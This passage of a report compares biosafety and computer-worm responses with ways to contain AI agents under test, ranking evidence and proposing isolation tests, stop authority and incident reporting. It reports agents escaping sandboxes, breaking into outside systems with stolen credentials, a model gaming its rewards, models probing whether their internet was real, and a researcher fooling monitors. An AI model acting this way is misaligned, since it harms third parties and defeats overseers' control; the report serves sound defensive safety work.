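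National figures for Q fever support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research* cites counts of 104 laboratory cases in the United States before 1951 and 80 between 1950 and 1963. A later catalogue of laboratory infections from 2001 to 2021 contained none. The evidence is weaker because nobody recorded how many people were handling the bacterium in each period.

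A vaccine also protects the worker without stopping the leak, so it did not help the photographer upstairs in Birmingham. Wilhelmsen and Hawley say vaccination should supplement safe practice, not replace it. It protects the public more when infected staff are the main way a germ leaves the building, as they were with SARS in Beijing.

### Needles that cover themselves

Research on hospital needles has a comparison group, which Fort Detrick lacked. A safety-engineered needle has a shield or retracts after use, so it cannot easily prick anyone. A hospital needlestick is a kind of barrier failure that laboratories also have, though it is not an escape from a contained experiment. Hospitals also know roughly how many people are at risk.

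The US Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to a requirement that employers provide such needles, and other countries followed. *Comparing risk changes of needlestick injuries between countries* (Ou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 studies from nine countries. In countries with a law, the injury rate fell by 22 per cent after it took effect. In countries without one, the rate fell by only 2 per cent between the earlier and later halves of each study, which could easily have been chance.

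Taiwan's figures support the idea that the safer needles themselves reduced injuries. Over five years, the share of intravenous catheters with a safety design rose from 30 to 93.7 per cent, and nurses' injuries from catheters fell from 1.3 to 0.07 per cent. Doctors' injuries fell less than nurses', perhaps because doctors used the safer devices less.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the countries with a law, individual results ranged from a 61 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. Most of the studies used hospitals' own reporting systems, and staff do not report every injury. Chambers, Mustard and Etches (2015) avoided that weakness by using emergency department records and compensation claims in *Trends in needlestick injury incidence following regulatory change in Ontario, Canada (2004–2012)*. *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers* describes the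 wider evidence for safety devices as ranging from low-quality and inconsistent to moderate.

Staffing can also undo some of the benefit of safety devices. *Time Trends of Percutaneous Injuries in Hospital Nurses* followed an Italian university hospital as it introduced safety devices between 2007 and 2016. Injuries fell by about 21 per cent a year throughout among day-shift nurses, but among night-shift nurses they fell by 19 per cent a year until 2012 and then rose by 13.5 per cent a year. By 2016, night nurses were much more likely than day nurses to be young or inexperienced.

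### When more reports are good news

Canada has required licensed laboratories to report accidents since the end of 2015. The table shows confirmed incidents that exposed someone to a pathogen or toxin. The 2022 figure comes from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023), and the others come from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

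| Period | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|
| 2016–2023 average | 55.5 |
| 2022 | 38 |
| 2023 | 61.5 |
| 2024 | 67.5 |

The increase in 2024 may not mean that Canadian laboratories became more dangerous. The difference from the earlier average was small enough to be chance, and work had returned to normal after the pandemic. The public health agency had also been teaching laboratories how to report, and the typical delay before a report fell to five days, the shortest since 2020. No comparable figures exist from before reporting was required, so we can't tell whether the requirement prevented accidents. The number of licences is also a crude measure of how much laboratory work is done, because one licence may cover a small laboratory or a very large one.

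A raw count of reports can mislead. Reports to the US Select Agent Program rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), but officials thought the rise probably reflected better awareness of the rules. At the Army's Fort Detrick institute, the rate of recorded incidents in level 4 laboratories rose almost fivefold between 2010 and 2011 because staff had started recording pinholes and small tears in outer gloves. Possible contacts with a pathogen in those laboratories fell from three to one.

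Later totals have changed much less. WKYC, an American television station, reported 233 possible releases for 2015, and the Federal Select Agent Program counted 273 for 2024. Over the same period the number of registered sites generally fell, to 230. But 190 of the 2024 reports came from unregistered laboratories, most of which do not normally work with these pathogens and find them by accident in patients' samples, so dividing 273 by 230 would not give the rate for registered sites.

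Infections are a better measure than spills because they are harder to overlook. From 2004 to 2010 there were 11, none fatal, and the rate at registered sites was about 1.6 per 10,000 approved workers a year. In 2024 no release made anyone ill, but only 8,902 people had approval to work with the pathogens, too few for one year to show that the rate had fallen. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.4 per 10,000, about twice the earlier figure. Even at the old rate, about one year in four would pass without an infection. It would take just over two years without an infection to show a decline.

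A lack of reports from a single site is even harder to interpret. Between 2013 and 2015, 201 of the 275 sites that CDC oversaw reported no thefts, losses or releases, and CDC worried that some of them were hiding problems. *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), looked at 21 sites and found no evidence of underreporting. The seven that had never reported anything averaged three laboratories each, compared with nine at the others, so they may simply have had fewer chances for an accident. However, eight of the 21 said fear of the consequences could discourage reporting.

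Compulsory reporting therefore deserves little credit so far for preventing escapes, but nobody could do most of the calculations in this section without it.

### SARS, drains and dead spores

No one is known to have caught the original SARS virus in a laboratory since the Beijing outbreak of 2004. The virus had escaped from laboratories in three cities within ten months, so going 22 years without another known case is unlikely to be luck. Singapore, Taiwan and China introduced new rules after the escapes, but the epidemic was over by then and far fewer laboratories had a reason to grow the virus, so nobody can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the reduced work.

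Later accidents suggest that the rules did not solve the wider problem of escapes. In 2019 a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria escaped in its exhaust. More than 10,000 people tested positive. In 2021 a researcher in Taipei caught COVID-19, most probably in a level 3 laboratory. Both accidents happened in places that had tightened their biosafety laws after 2003, although neither involved the original SARS virus and the first was in a factory rather than a research laboratory.

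At Pirbright, a single accident is stronger evidence than the years without an outbreak. Outbreaks used to occur about once every 25 years, so it would take 75 years without one, until 2082, to show by waiting alone that escapes had become rarer. A faulty valve already tested the repaired drains in November 2007, though only once.

Validated inactivation also has direct evidence, because a laboratory can use a kill curve to test whether the treatment works instead of waiting for an accident. By counting successes alone, a laboratory that has treated 100 batches without a failure can rule out only a failure rate above 3 per cent, and it would need three million such batches to demonstrate a rate of one in a million. A kill curve can be extrapolated to rates that low, which is reasonable as long as staff keep to the conditions they tested. It is still unknown whether live shipments became rarer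 after the 2017 rule.

### The worms that came after Morris

The creation of the emergency team CERT did not prevent larger worms. The table lists six of the best known.

| Worm | Date | How long a repair had been available | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | July 2001 | A month | About 359,000 computers in 14 hours |
| Slammer | January 2003 | Six months | At least 75,000, most of them within ten minutes |
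| Blaster | August 2003 | Under four weeks | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Four weeks | Millions |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | Two months | Over 200,000 in about 150 countries |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Three months, though it also used stolen passwords | Whole company networks; damage of about $10 billion |

In 1988 volunteers had to write the patches while the worm was spreading. In every case from 2001 on, the software company had already published a patch for the main flaw, but people had not installed it. An emergency team cannot do much about that, and it cannot respond to a worm like Slammer, which had reached most of its victims before anyone could have read a warning.

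In 2003 Spafford called CERT "of questionable impact in incident response". Its announcements often came weeks or months after mailing lists had carried the same news, and it seemed to have played little part in the response to several recent worms. He thought the Morris worm had shown that many people working together do better than a single centre. But CERT's job was to coordinate, so how quickly administrators recovered would be a fairer test of it than the number of worms. Nobody kept those figures, and Spafford complained that no organisation was collecting reports of even most security incidents.

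His wider complaint was that the computing profession had failed to either learn or value the lessons of 1988. Misplaced trust between computers, programs that did not check the length of their input, and unsafe default settings had all helped the Morris worm, and all were still common. Unchecked input lengths alone caused more than a quarter of newly reported flaws. The profession had learned one lesson, as every modern version of Unix could now hide its encrypted passwords from ordinary users.

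Spafford also noted that new malicious programs had gone from about one a month in 1988 to more than ten a day. That is a 300-fold rise, but the Internet had grown nearly 3,000-fold, from 60,000 computers to roughly 170 million, so there were fewer new malicious programs per computer. But a single program could now infect hundreds of thousands of machines. Spafford thought computers had become more alike and their operators less expert, so one flaw exposed many more machines.

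The most important change came just after he wrote. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, which stopped strangers on the Internet from reaching most of the services that worms attacked. The update also encouraged people to turn on automatic updates and made some common programming errors harder to exploit. Large worms like Code Red had been arriving several times a year. After that they became rare, even as the number of computers online kept growing.

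A rival explanation is that worms became rarer because few people wanted to write them. Around the same time, criminals learned to make money from computers by stealing bank details, sending spam and later demanding ransoms. A worm that disrupts much of the Internet attracts attention and ruins that business, so a thief would rather go unnoticed. This explanation fits the later cases quite well, since the American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia's armed forces, not on ordinary criminals.

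The Zotob worm helps separate the two explanations. In August 2005 it hit mostly computers running Windows 2000, while those running the updated Windows XP were largely spared. Both groups faced the same attackers with the same motives, so the difference must lie in the computers, although Zotob alone cannot show whether the firewall or the safer code mattered more. Attacks also became harder to carry out, which supports the same conclusion. In 1988 a graduate student could find his own way into thousands of machines, but WannaCry and NotPetya relied on an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency.

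The technical changes probably deserve a good part of the credit, but only for worms that break in from outside. NotPetya first reached its victims inside an update to Ukrainian accounting software, which they had good reason to install. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of software packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. It reached hundreds of packages, a second wave followed in November, and more self-spreading package attacks came in 2026. A firewall does not stop infected software that a developer has chosen to download, and automatic updating can deliver it faster.

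### Punishment, guidance and pauses

Punishment deters people only if they expect it. Spafford reported that people had written tens of thousands of viruses and worms since 1988, but that fewer than a dozen people had ever been convicted of crimes involving malicious software. The man who wrote the ILOVEYOU program, which spread around the world in 2000, went free because the Philippines had no law against what he had done.

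In laboratories, fear of the consequences can also keep accidents and illnesses hidden, as it did in Taipei. Fort Detrick's promise not to discipline anyone for reporting looks wiser. One of the American laboratories suggested the sensible compromise of telling staff that only concealment puts their jobs at risk. Managers who ignore a known danger could still face penalties, but there are no figures to show that such penalties make escapes rarer.

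The timing of guidance documents gives little evidence that they made escapes rarer. Britain had an interim safety code for smallpox before the Birmingham outbreak, and WHO issued new advice on SARS before the Beijing outbreak. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* reports that the number of laboratory infections a year has gradually fallen since 1965. But *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* dates WHO's first laboratory biosafety manual to 1983, so the manual cannot have started the decline. It may have helped sustain the decline by spreading practices that places like Fort Detrick had already developed.

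In the United States, most laboratory safety still depends on guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that, outside the Select Agent Program, no general federal law has enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratories, and that privately funded research mostly falls outside federal policy. Guidance is inexpensive and gives people something to train from, but a laboratory can ignore it.

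A temporary pause works while it lasts, because it cuts exposure to zero. A laboratory that stops for three months avoids about a quarter of that year's expected escapes, if it does not rush to catch up afterwards. Any benefit after the pause depends on what people did during it. Merial's three-month stop at Pirbright gave time to repair the drains, but CDC scientists sent out possibly live Ebola virus only five months after the agency halted transfers in 2014. The pauses and new controls that the AI developers introduced in 2026 are too recent to judge by whether escapes recur.

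### The responses in order

The responses are ranked by how good the evidence is that each made escapes or infections rarer, not by how useful each might be.

| Rank | Response | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer sites with the pathogen | No British smallpox outbreak in 48 years, against about 12 expected | Says little about safety at the remaining sites |
| 2 | Vaccinating staff | Tularemia at Fort Detrick fell from 15 cases a year to one | Other precautions improved too, and the neighbours stay unprotected |
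| 3 | Safer needles required by law | Injuries fell by 22 per cent, against 2 per cent without a law | Results varied widely, and staffing matters |
| 4 | Safety cabinets and training | Prevented most anthrax and plague infections at Fort Detrick | Not enough for germs that infect at very low doses |
| 5 | Repairing the barrier that failed | Pirbright's drains held the next release | One event, of unknown size |
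| 6 | Validated inactivation | Kill curves measured in the laboratory | Nobody counts failures per batch |
| 7 | Default firewalls, automatic updates and safer code | Large network worms became rare after 2004 | Criminals came to prefer quiet intrusions, and newer worms use trusted software |
| 8 | National rules after SARS | No known laboratory infection with the original virus since 2004 | Far less work with the virus |
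| 9 | Temporary pauses | No exposure during the pause | No lasting effect unless someone fixes the fault |
| 10 | Compulsory incident reporting | Reports rose or held steady | Better reporting hides any fall in accidents |
| 11 | Emergency response teams | Larger worms followed CERT's creation | Nobody measured whether recovery became faster |
| 12 | Guidance documents | Escapes followed new guidance in Birmingham and Beijing | It may have spread good practice slowly |
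| 13 | Punishment | Very few convictions, and no sign of fewer worms | Fear of it discourages reporting |

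## What agent research should adopt

A team about to test a capable agent can use most of the better-supported responses. The table lists six practices in the order the team would need them. Vaccination has no close equivalent for agents, because an escaped agent mostly harms strangers whose computers the team cannot protect in advance.

| Practice | Case that supports it | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
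|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off safeguards in fewer runs and fewer places | WHO cut smallpox laboratories from 75 to two | Fewer measurements and fewer outside testers | Someone finds an unprotected run that nobody had listed |
| Have an independent person test the isolation before each campaign | A customer found Dugway's live anthrax | Delay, and the time of skilled staff | The tester misses a gap that a colleague opened on purpose |
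| Give a named person stop authority, and rehearse its use | AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert | False alarms interrupt good runs | Drills get slower, or real alerts never lead to a stop |
| Send every near miss to one place | OpenAI's responders did not know what another team had seen in May | Staff time to sort the reports | Outsiders report problems that insiders had already seen |
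| Require evidence before a restart | OpenAI's agents reached the internet again about two days after it rebuilt the package service | Idle computers and later releases | The same kind of fault returns after sign-off |
| Hold partners to the same rules | Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the test set-up | Small testers may drop out | A partner cannot produce the isolation test for a given run |

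### Fewer runs without safeguards

WHO began its smallpox campaign by finding out who held the virus. A team can likewise list every place where a model runs without its usual safeguards, who approved each one, and when that approval ends.

Safeguards should also be on by default, unless someone asks for an exception. Xbow, whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission, once forgot to switch on its guardrails for a laboratory test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the agent broke into a system and used stolen credentials to explore the target's other accounts. If the guardrails had been on by default, forgetting would have done no harm. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running less protected agents.

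A team can also remove fewer safeguards from each run. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents. In all of them, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A hacking test may need the classifiers off, but it seldom needs all three conditions.

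Release schedules make this practice harder. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days. Doing the same runs in less time doesn't reduce exposure, and it leaves less time for checks. The Birmingham smallpox laboratory became more dangerous in the same way as its closing date approached.

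### An independent test of the isolation

The isolation should be tested by someone who did not build the sandbox and does not need the results of the evaluation. They should work from the agent's position inside the sandbox and try to reach anything the plan says is out of reach. Their approval should lapse when anyone changes the set-up or brings in a new model.

A long series of passes may only mean that the test is too weak to detect failures, as happened with Dugway's certificates. A colleague can check this by occasionally opening a harmless gap in the containment, without telling the tester, and seeing whether the test detects it.

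In a similar test of monitoring (METR, 2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors were not reading the researcher's notes. METR thought they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been, so the models of that time would have found it very hard to do the same.

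In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could make good independent testers, but a general review of monitoring does not replace testing a particular sandbox before a particular campaign.

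### Someone who can say stop

The person with the authority to stop a test should not be the person running it. In Birmingham, Henry Bedson chaired the committee that was supposed to oversee his own laboratory.

The holder also needs a short list of events that require a stop, whatever the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts a decision that OpenAI's on-call staff made on 27 June. A rule that agents must stop if they contact one another would have spared them that decision.

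*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who argues that a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He thinks each new capability an agent gains should prompt a fresh decision about whether to continue. A stolen password or a newly reachable server would be a sensible trigger.

OpenAI plans to define which behaviour requires escalation, and who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to use. It is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not answer.

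A rule that pauses testing at every alert will also pause it for false alarms. If one alert in 200 comes from a real escape and each pause lasts two hours, the team loses 400 hours of testing for every escape it stops. A team with a few alerts a week may accept that, but one with thousands of agents will need better detectors before people trust the rule.

Agent researchers should hold drills that halt a real run, preferably at an inconvenient hour. In 2025, IST held two tabletop exercises on an AI company losing control of a model, and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues for larger-scale emergency plans in case an AI failure disrupts essential services.

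### Tens of thousands of reports

If near misses had been reported in a single place, the same people would have seen both OpenAI's May sighting and its June alert. The Next Web quotes OpenAI as admitting that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

It would also receive a great many reports. On 26 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure, which came from unnamed sources, is not a count of escapes, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. But with this many incidents, people cannot investigate every report in depth.

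METR proposes that companies log all such incidents and commission deeper investigations of the worst, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers by May 2026. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

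The person who sorts the reports may miss real problems. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use. A second person should therefore re-examine a random sample of the reports that the first reviewer dismissed.

### Evidence before a restart

Before restarting, the team should show that it has closed the route the agent used, looked for similar routes, and checked whether the model learned anything from the escape. The last check has no equivalent when a laboratory reopens after an escape. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version.

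Anthropic made a more thorough stop in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems and readmitted those only after repairs. Nobody could add new tasks during the freeze.

A team does not always need a complete explanation of a failure before restarting an experiment, but without one it should at least add a barrier that works whatever the cause was. Shoch and Hupp restarted their worms without a complete explanation, but they added the worm watcher.

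### The same rules for partners

In response to the dispute over the drains at Pirbright, Callaghan proposed a "controlling mind" for the whole site. A developer and its testing partner likewise need one named person who is responsible for the isolation, regardless of who owns the machines.

The developer should back up written commitments with unannounced checks and the ability to cut off access to the model. Partners, in turn, need the right to refuse a rushed schedule. Anthropic values outside partners for their more varied tests and independent view, so rules that only the richest testers can afford to follow would make these partnerships less useful.

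### What 705,000 clean runs would prove

Suppose a team adopts all six practices and wants to show that break-ins have become ten times rarer. Anthropic's July search found six affected runs in 141,006, a baseline of about 4.3 per 100,000. By the rule of three, the team would need about 705,000 runs without a break-in to show a rate of 0.43 per 100,000 or lower, and would have to search them as thoroughly as Anthropic searched the originals.

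| Improvement the team wants to show | Clean runs it needs |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 141,000 |
| Tenfold | 705,000 |
| Hundredfold | 7.05 million |

A team that had made break-ins ten times rarer would still expect about three in 705,000 runs. It would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, the result it would need to prove the improvement. To have a good chance of proving a tenfold improvement, it would have to make break-ins much more than ten times rarer.

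The starting rate is also uncertain because the runs were clustered. Four of the six came from one exercise and hit the same company, so there were only three separate incidents. Three incidents could come from a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, or a rate between 0.4 and 6.2 per 100,000 runs. If the old rate was at the low end, it was already close to the team's target, and 705,000 clean runs would not show any improvement.

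Clean runs also come in clusters. If the team ran 700 exercises about 1,000 times each, every run of an exercise would share the same set-up and mistakes. For testing isolation, that is closer to 700 tests than to 700,000, so clean results could rule out only faults that affect more than about one in 230 set-ups.

Anthropic's July search also missed the January incident and other transcripts with internet access, so it undercounted both affected runs and total runs. Seven affected runs among the 481 million transcripts in its wider search would be about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, although the incidents are almost the same. Most of the extra transcripts came from work with little chance of a break-in, and a transcript is not always a complete run.

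The detection rate may also change. If later monitors catch only half the share of break-ins that the July search caught, the recorded number will halve even if the actual number stays the same.

Testing the model's behaviour directly takes far fewer runs than waiting for accidents. A laboratory can likewise use a kill curve instead of waiting for an accident. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Differences that large are unlikely to be chance. But an automated tester was provoking the models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

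### Where agents differ from microbes

A filter that stops anthrax will keep stopping it if someone maintains it, but a sandbox's strength depends on which model is inside. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up, so their failure to get out was weak evidence of what the next model would do.

Behaviour also does not improve steadily from one model to the next, so the team has to test each version. In another of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. But when Anthropic replayed part of the internal research model's attack, the newer Opus 5 backed off less often than the model that had carried it out.

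Agents that can communicate are also riskier than the same number of agents running separately, because they can share what they find. A microbe passes a useful mutation mainly to its descendants, but one note on OpenAI's message board could help hundreds of agents working on unrelated tasks. Once one agent finds a gap, the team should assume that every agent with access to the same shared service knows about it.

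In other ways agents are easier to study and control. Anthropic and AISI could replay their agents' decisions with one detail changed, whereas nobody could rerun the Birmingham leak with the duct sealed. A developer can also halt thousands of agents at once, while no command can stop a virus outside a laboratory. But halting agents does not undo what they have already done, such as stealing passwords or publishing material online. It also works only on computers that the developer controls.

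### Better walls or better behaviour

Security specialists who put containment first regard the summer's incidents as ordinary engineering failures. Aviv Nahum of the security company Above Security called them "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, another security company, said that if safety depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability". Anthropic's belief that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents supports the containment-first view. Isolation is also practical, because a team can test it this week.

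One reason to work on agents' behaviour is that containment sometimes fails. Anthropic wrote that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they doubted that companies could prevent all problematic behaviour, because models find routes that people have not thought of. Customers also use agents on the open internet, where no sandbox surrounds the whole task.

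Training can help, but nobody should rely on it for containment. Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and gave one copy a wider range of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

For a hacking test, containment should come first. The team is running the test partly because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave, so it cannot rely on good behaviour as a safeguard. After release, safety depends more on the model's behaviour and less on containment, because people want agents that can act on real systems.

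The main objection to tight isolation is that it makes tests unrealistic. An agent that cannot download a common tool may fail a task that a real attacker would complete, and the developer would then underestimate the danger. AISI had opened its tests to the internet for this reason. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

An offline copy of the internet is a possible compromise, and OpenAI now restricts its riskiest research work to stored copies of the web pages and software it needs. But better copies could make models more likely to mistake the real internet for a copy. The internal research model in Anthropic's incidents spent a long time checking whether its internet was real, and wrongly concluded it was on a full replica. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely on simulations may tend to assume they are in one.

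Teams could keep most tests offline and allow internet access only for questions that need it. Anthropic now considers internet access for its partners' tests case by case, looking at whether the partner can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted area.

### Ideas borrowed from older fields

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy is the most direct borrowing from microbiology. It defined AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels, but assigned them mainly according to what a model could do, whereas a biosafety committee assigns a level to a specific piece of work. The work matters for AI too, because the same model needs stronger containment during a hacking test without safeguards than while summarising documents.

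In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, set up a similar response team for flaws and attacks involving AI systems. Spafford complained that CERT's announcements came too late. An AI response team would have the same problem if it had to learn about incidents from the press, so it would need authority to get information from companies quickly.

Other proposals draw on aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, to see what each framework commits its company to do. OpenAI wants to borrow safety cases from the same industries but concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI. Each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed, whereas aircraft engineers mostly know what each part is for.

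### How serious is an incident?

A common scale would help companies compare incidents and decide which need an outside investigation. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It looks for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, manipulation, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

| IST level | Evidence |
|---|---|
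| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | The behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more of the behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections do not work, and large-scale harm is hard to limit |

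On 6 August IST put the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at level 2, which is arguably too high or too low. The incidents all began in tests, which suggests level 1, but they affected real systems. IST found three of its behaviours in the AISI case alone, which is one of the marks of level 4. It is unclear from the published summary whether a case needs all the marks of a level or only one. The rating came before researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had reached a wiki and many other sites.

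*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses three degrees instead, called deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Apollo Research based them on how much harm an event does, how many people it affects and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national-level event. The known incidents of 2026 fit that description fairly well.

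IST's scale rates incidents by how strong the evidence is that control is weakening, so a harmless incident can rate high. Apollo's scale measures damage and would put most near misses at or below its lowest level. IST's scale would therefore be more useful to a team deciding which near misses to investigate.

### What developers have to report

The main laws differ in what they require and when they take effect. The American entries below come from two 2026 articles, *New York RAISE Act* in The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Next Web described the European powers in August.

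| Law | Start | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers have protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
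| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 | Providers report serious incidents; the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These deadlines apply only to incidents that qualify. Under California's law as passed in 2025, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It is also a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get round controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to produce it. Most near misses will meet neither definition. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether it meets the second.

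OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, has a similar outlook. It concerns severe risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it covers internal models only in some cases, though it covers released ones. As Stelling and colleagues observe, new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account, although the companies write the frameworks themselves.

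The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the European rules excludes such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers would not cover the stage at which these escapes happened.

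Aviation treats accidents and near misses differently. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents whether or not the airline agrees. Pilots and mechanics can report lesser mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

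AI laws have concentrated on serious incidents, setting reporting deadlines and fines. That suits the Hugging Face break-in, where outsiders needed protection quickly, but it gives an engineer little reason to report a misconfigured sandbox that harmed nobody. A confidential reporting scheme run by a body without enforcement powers would fill that gap, and Fort Detrick's policy of not disciplining people for reporting accidents suggests that it could work. The law would still require companies to report actual break-ins, so that they could not use confidentiality to hide them.

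The aviation model would need some changes. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so removing names might not hide which one had the problem. Pilots usually know when something has gone wrong, but nobody at Anthropic knew until someone searched the transcripts, so an AI scheme would need automated reports as well as human ones. It would also have to keep technical details out of its public summaries, because attackers and agents that read the summaries could use them.
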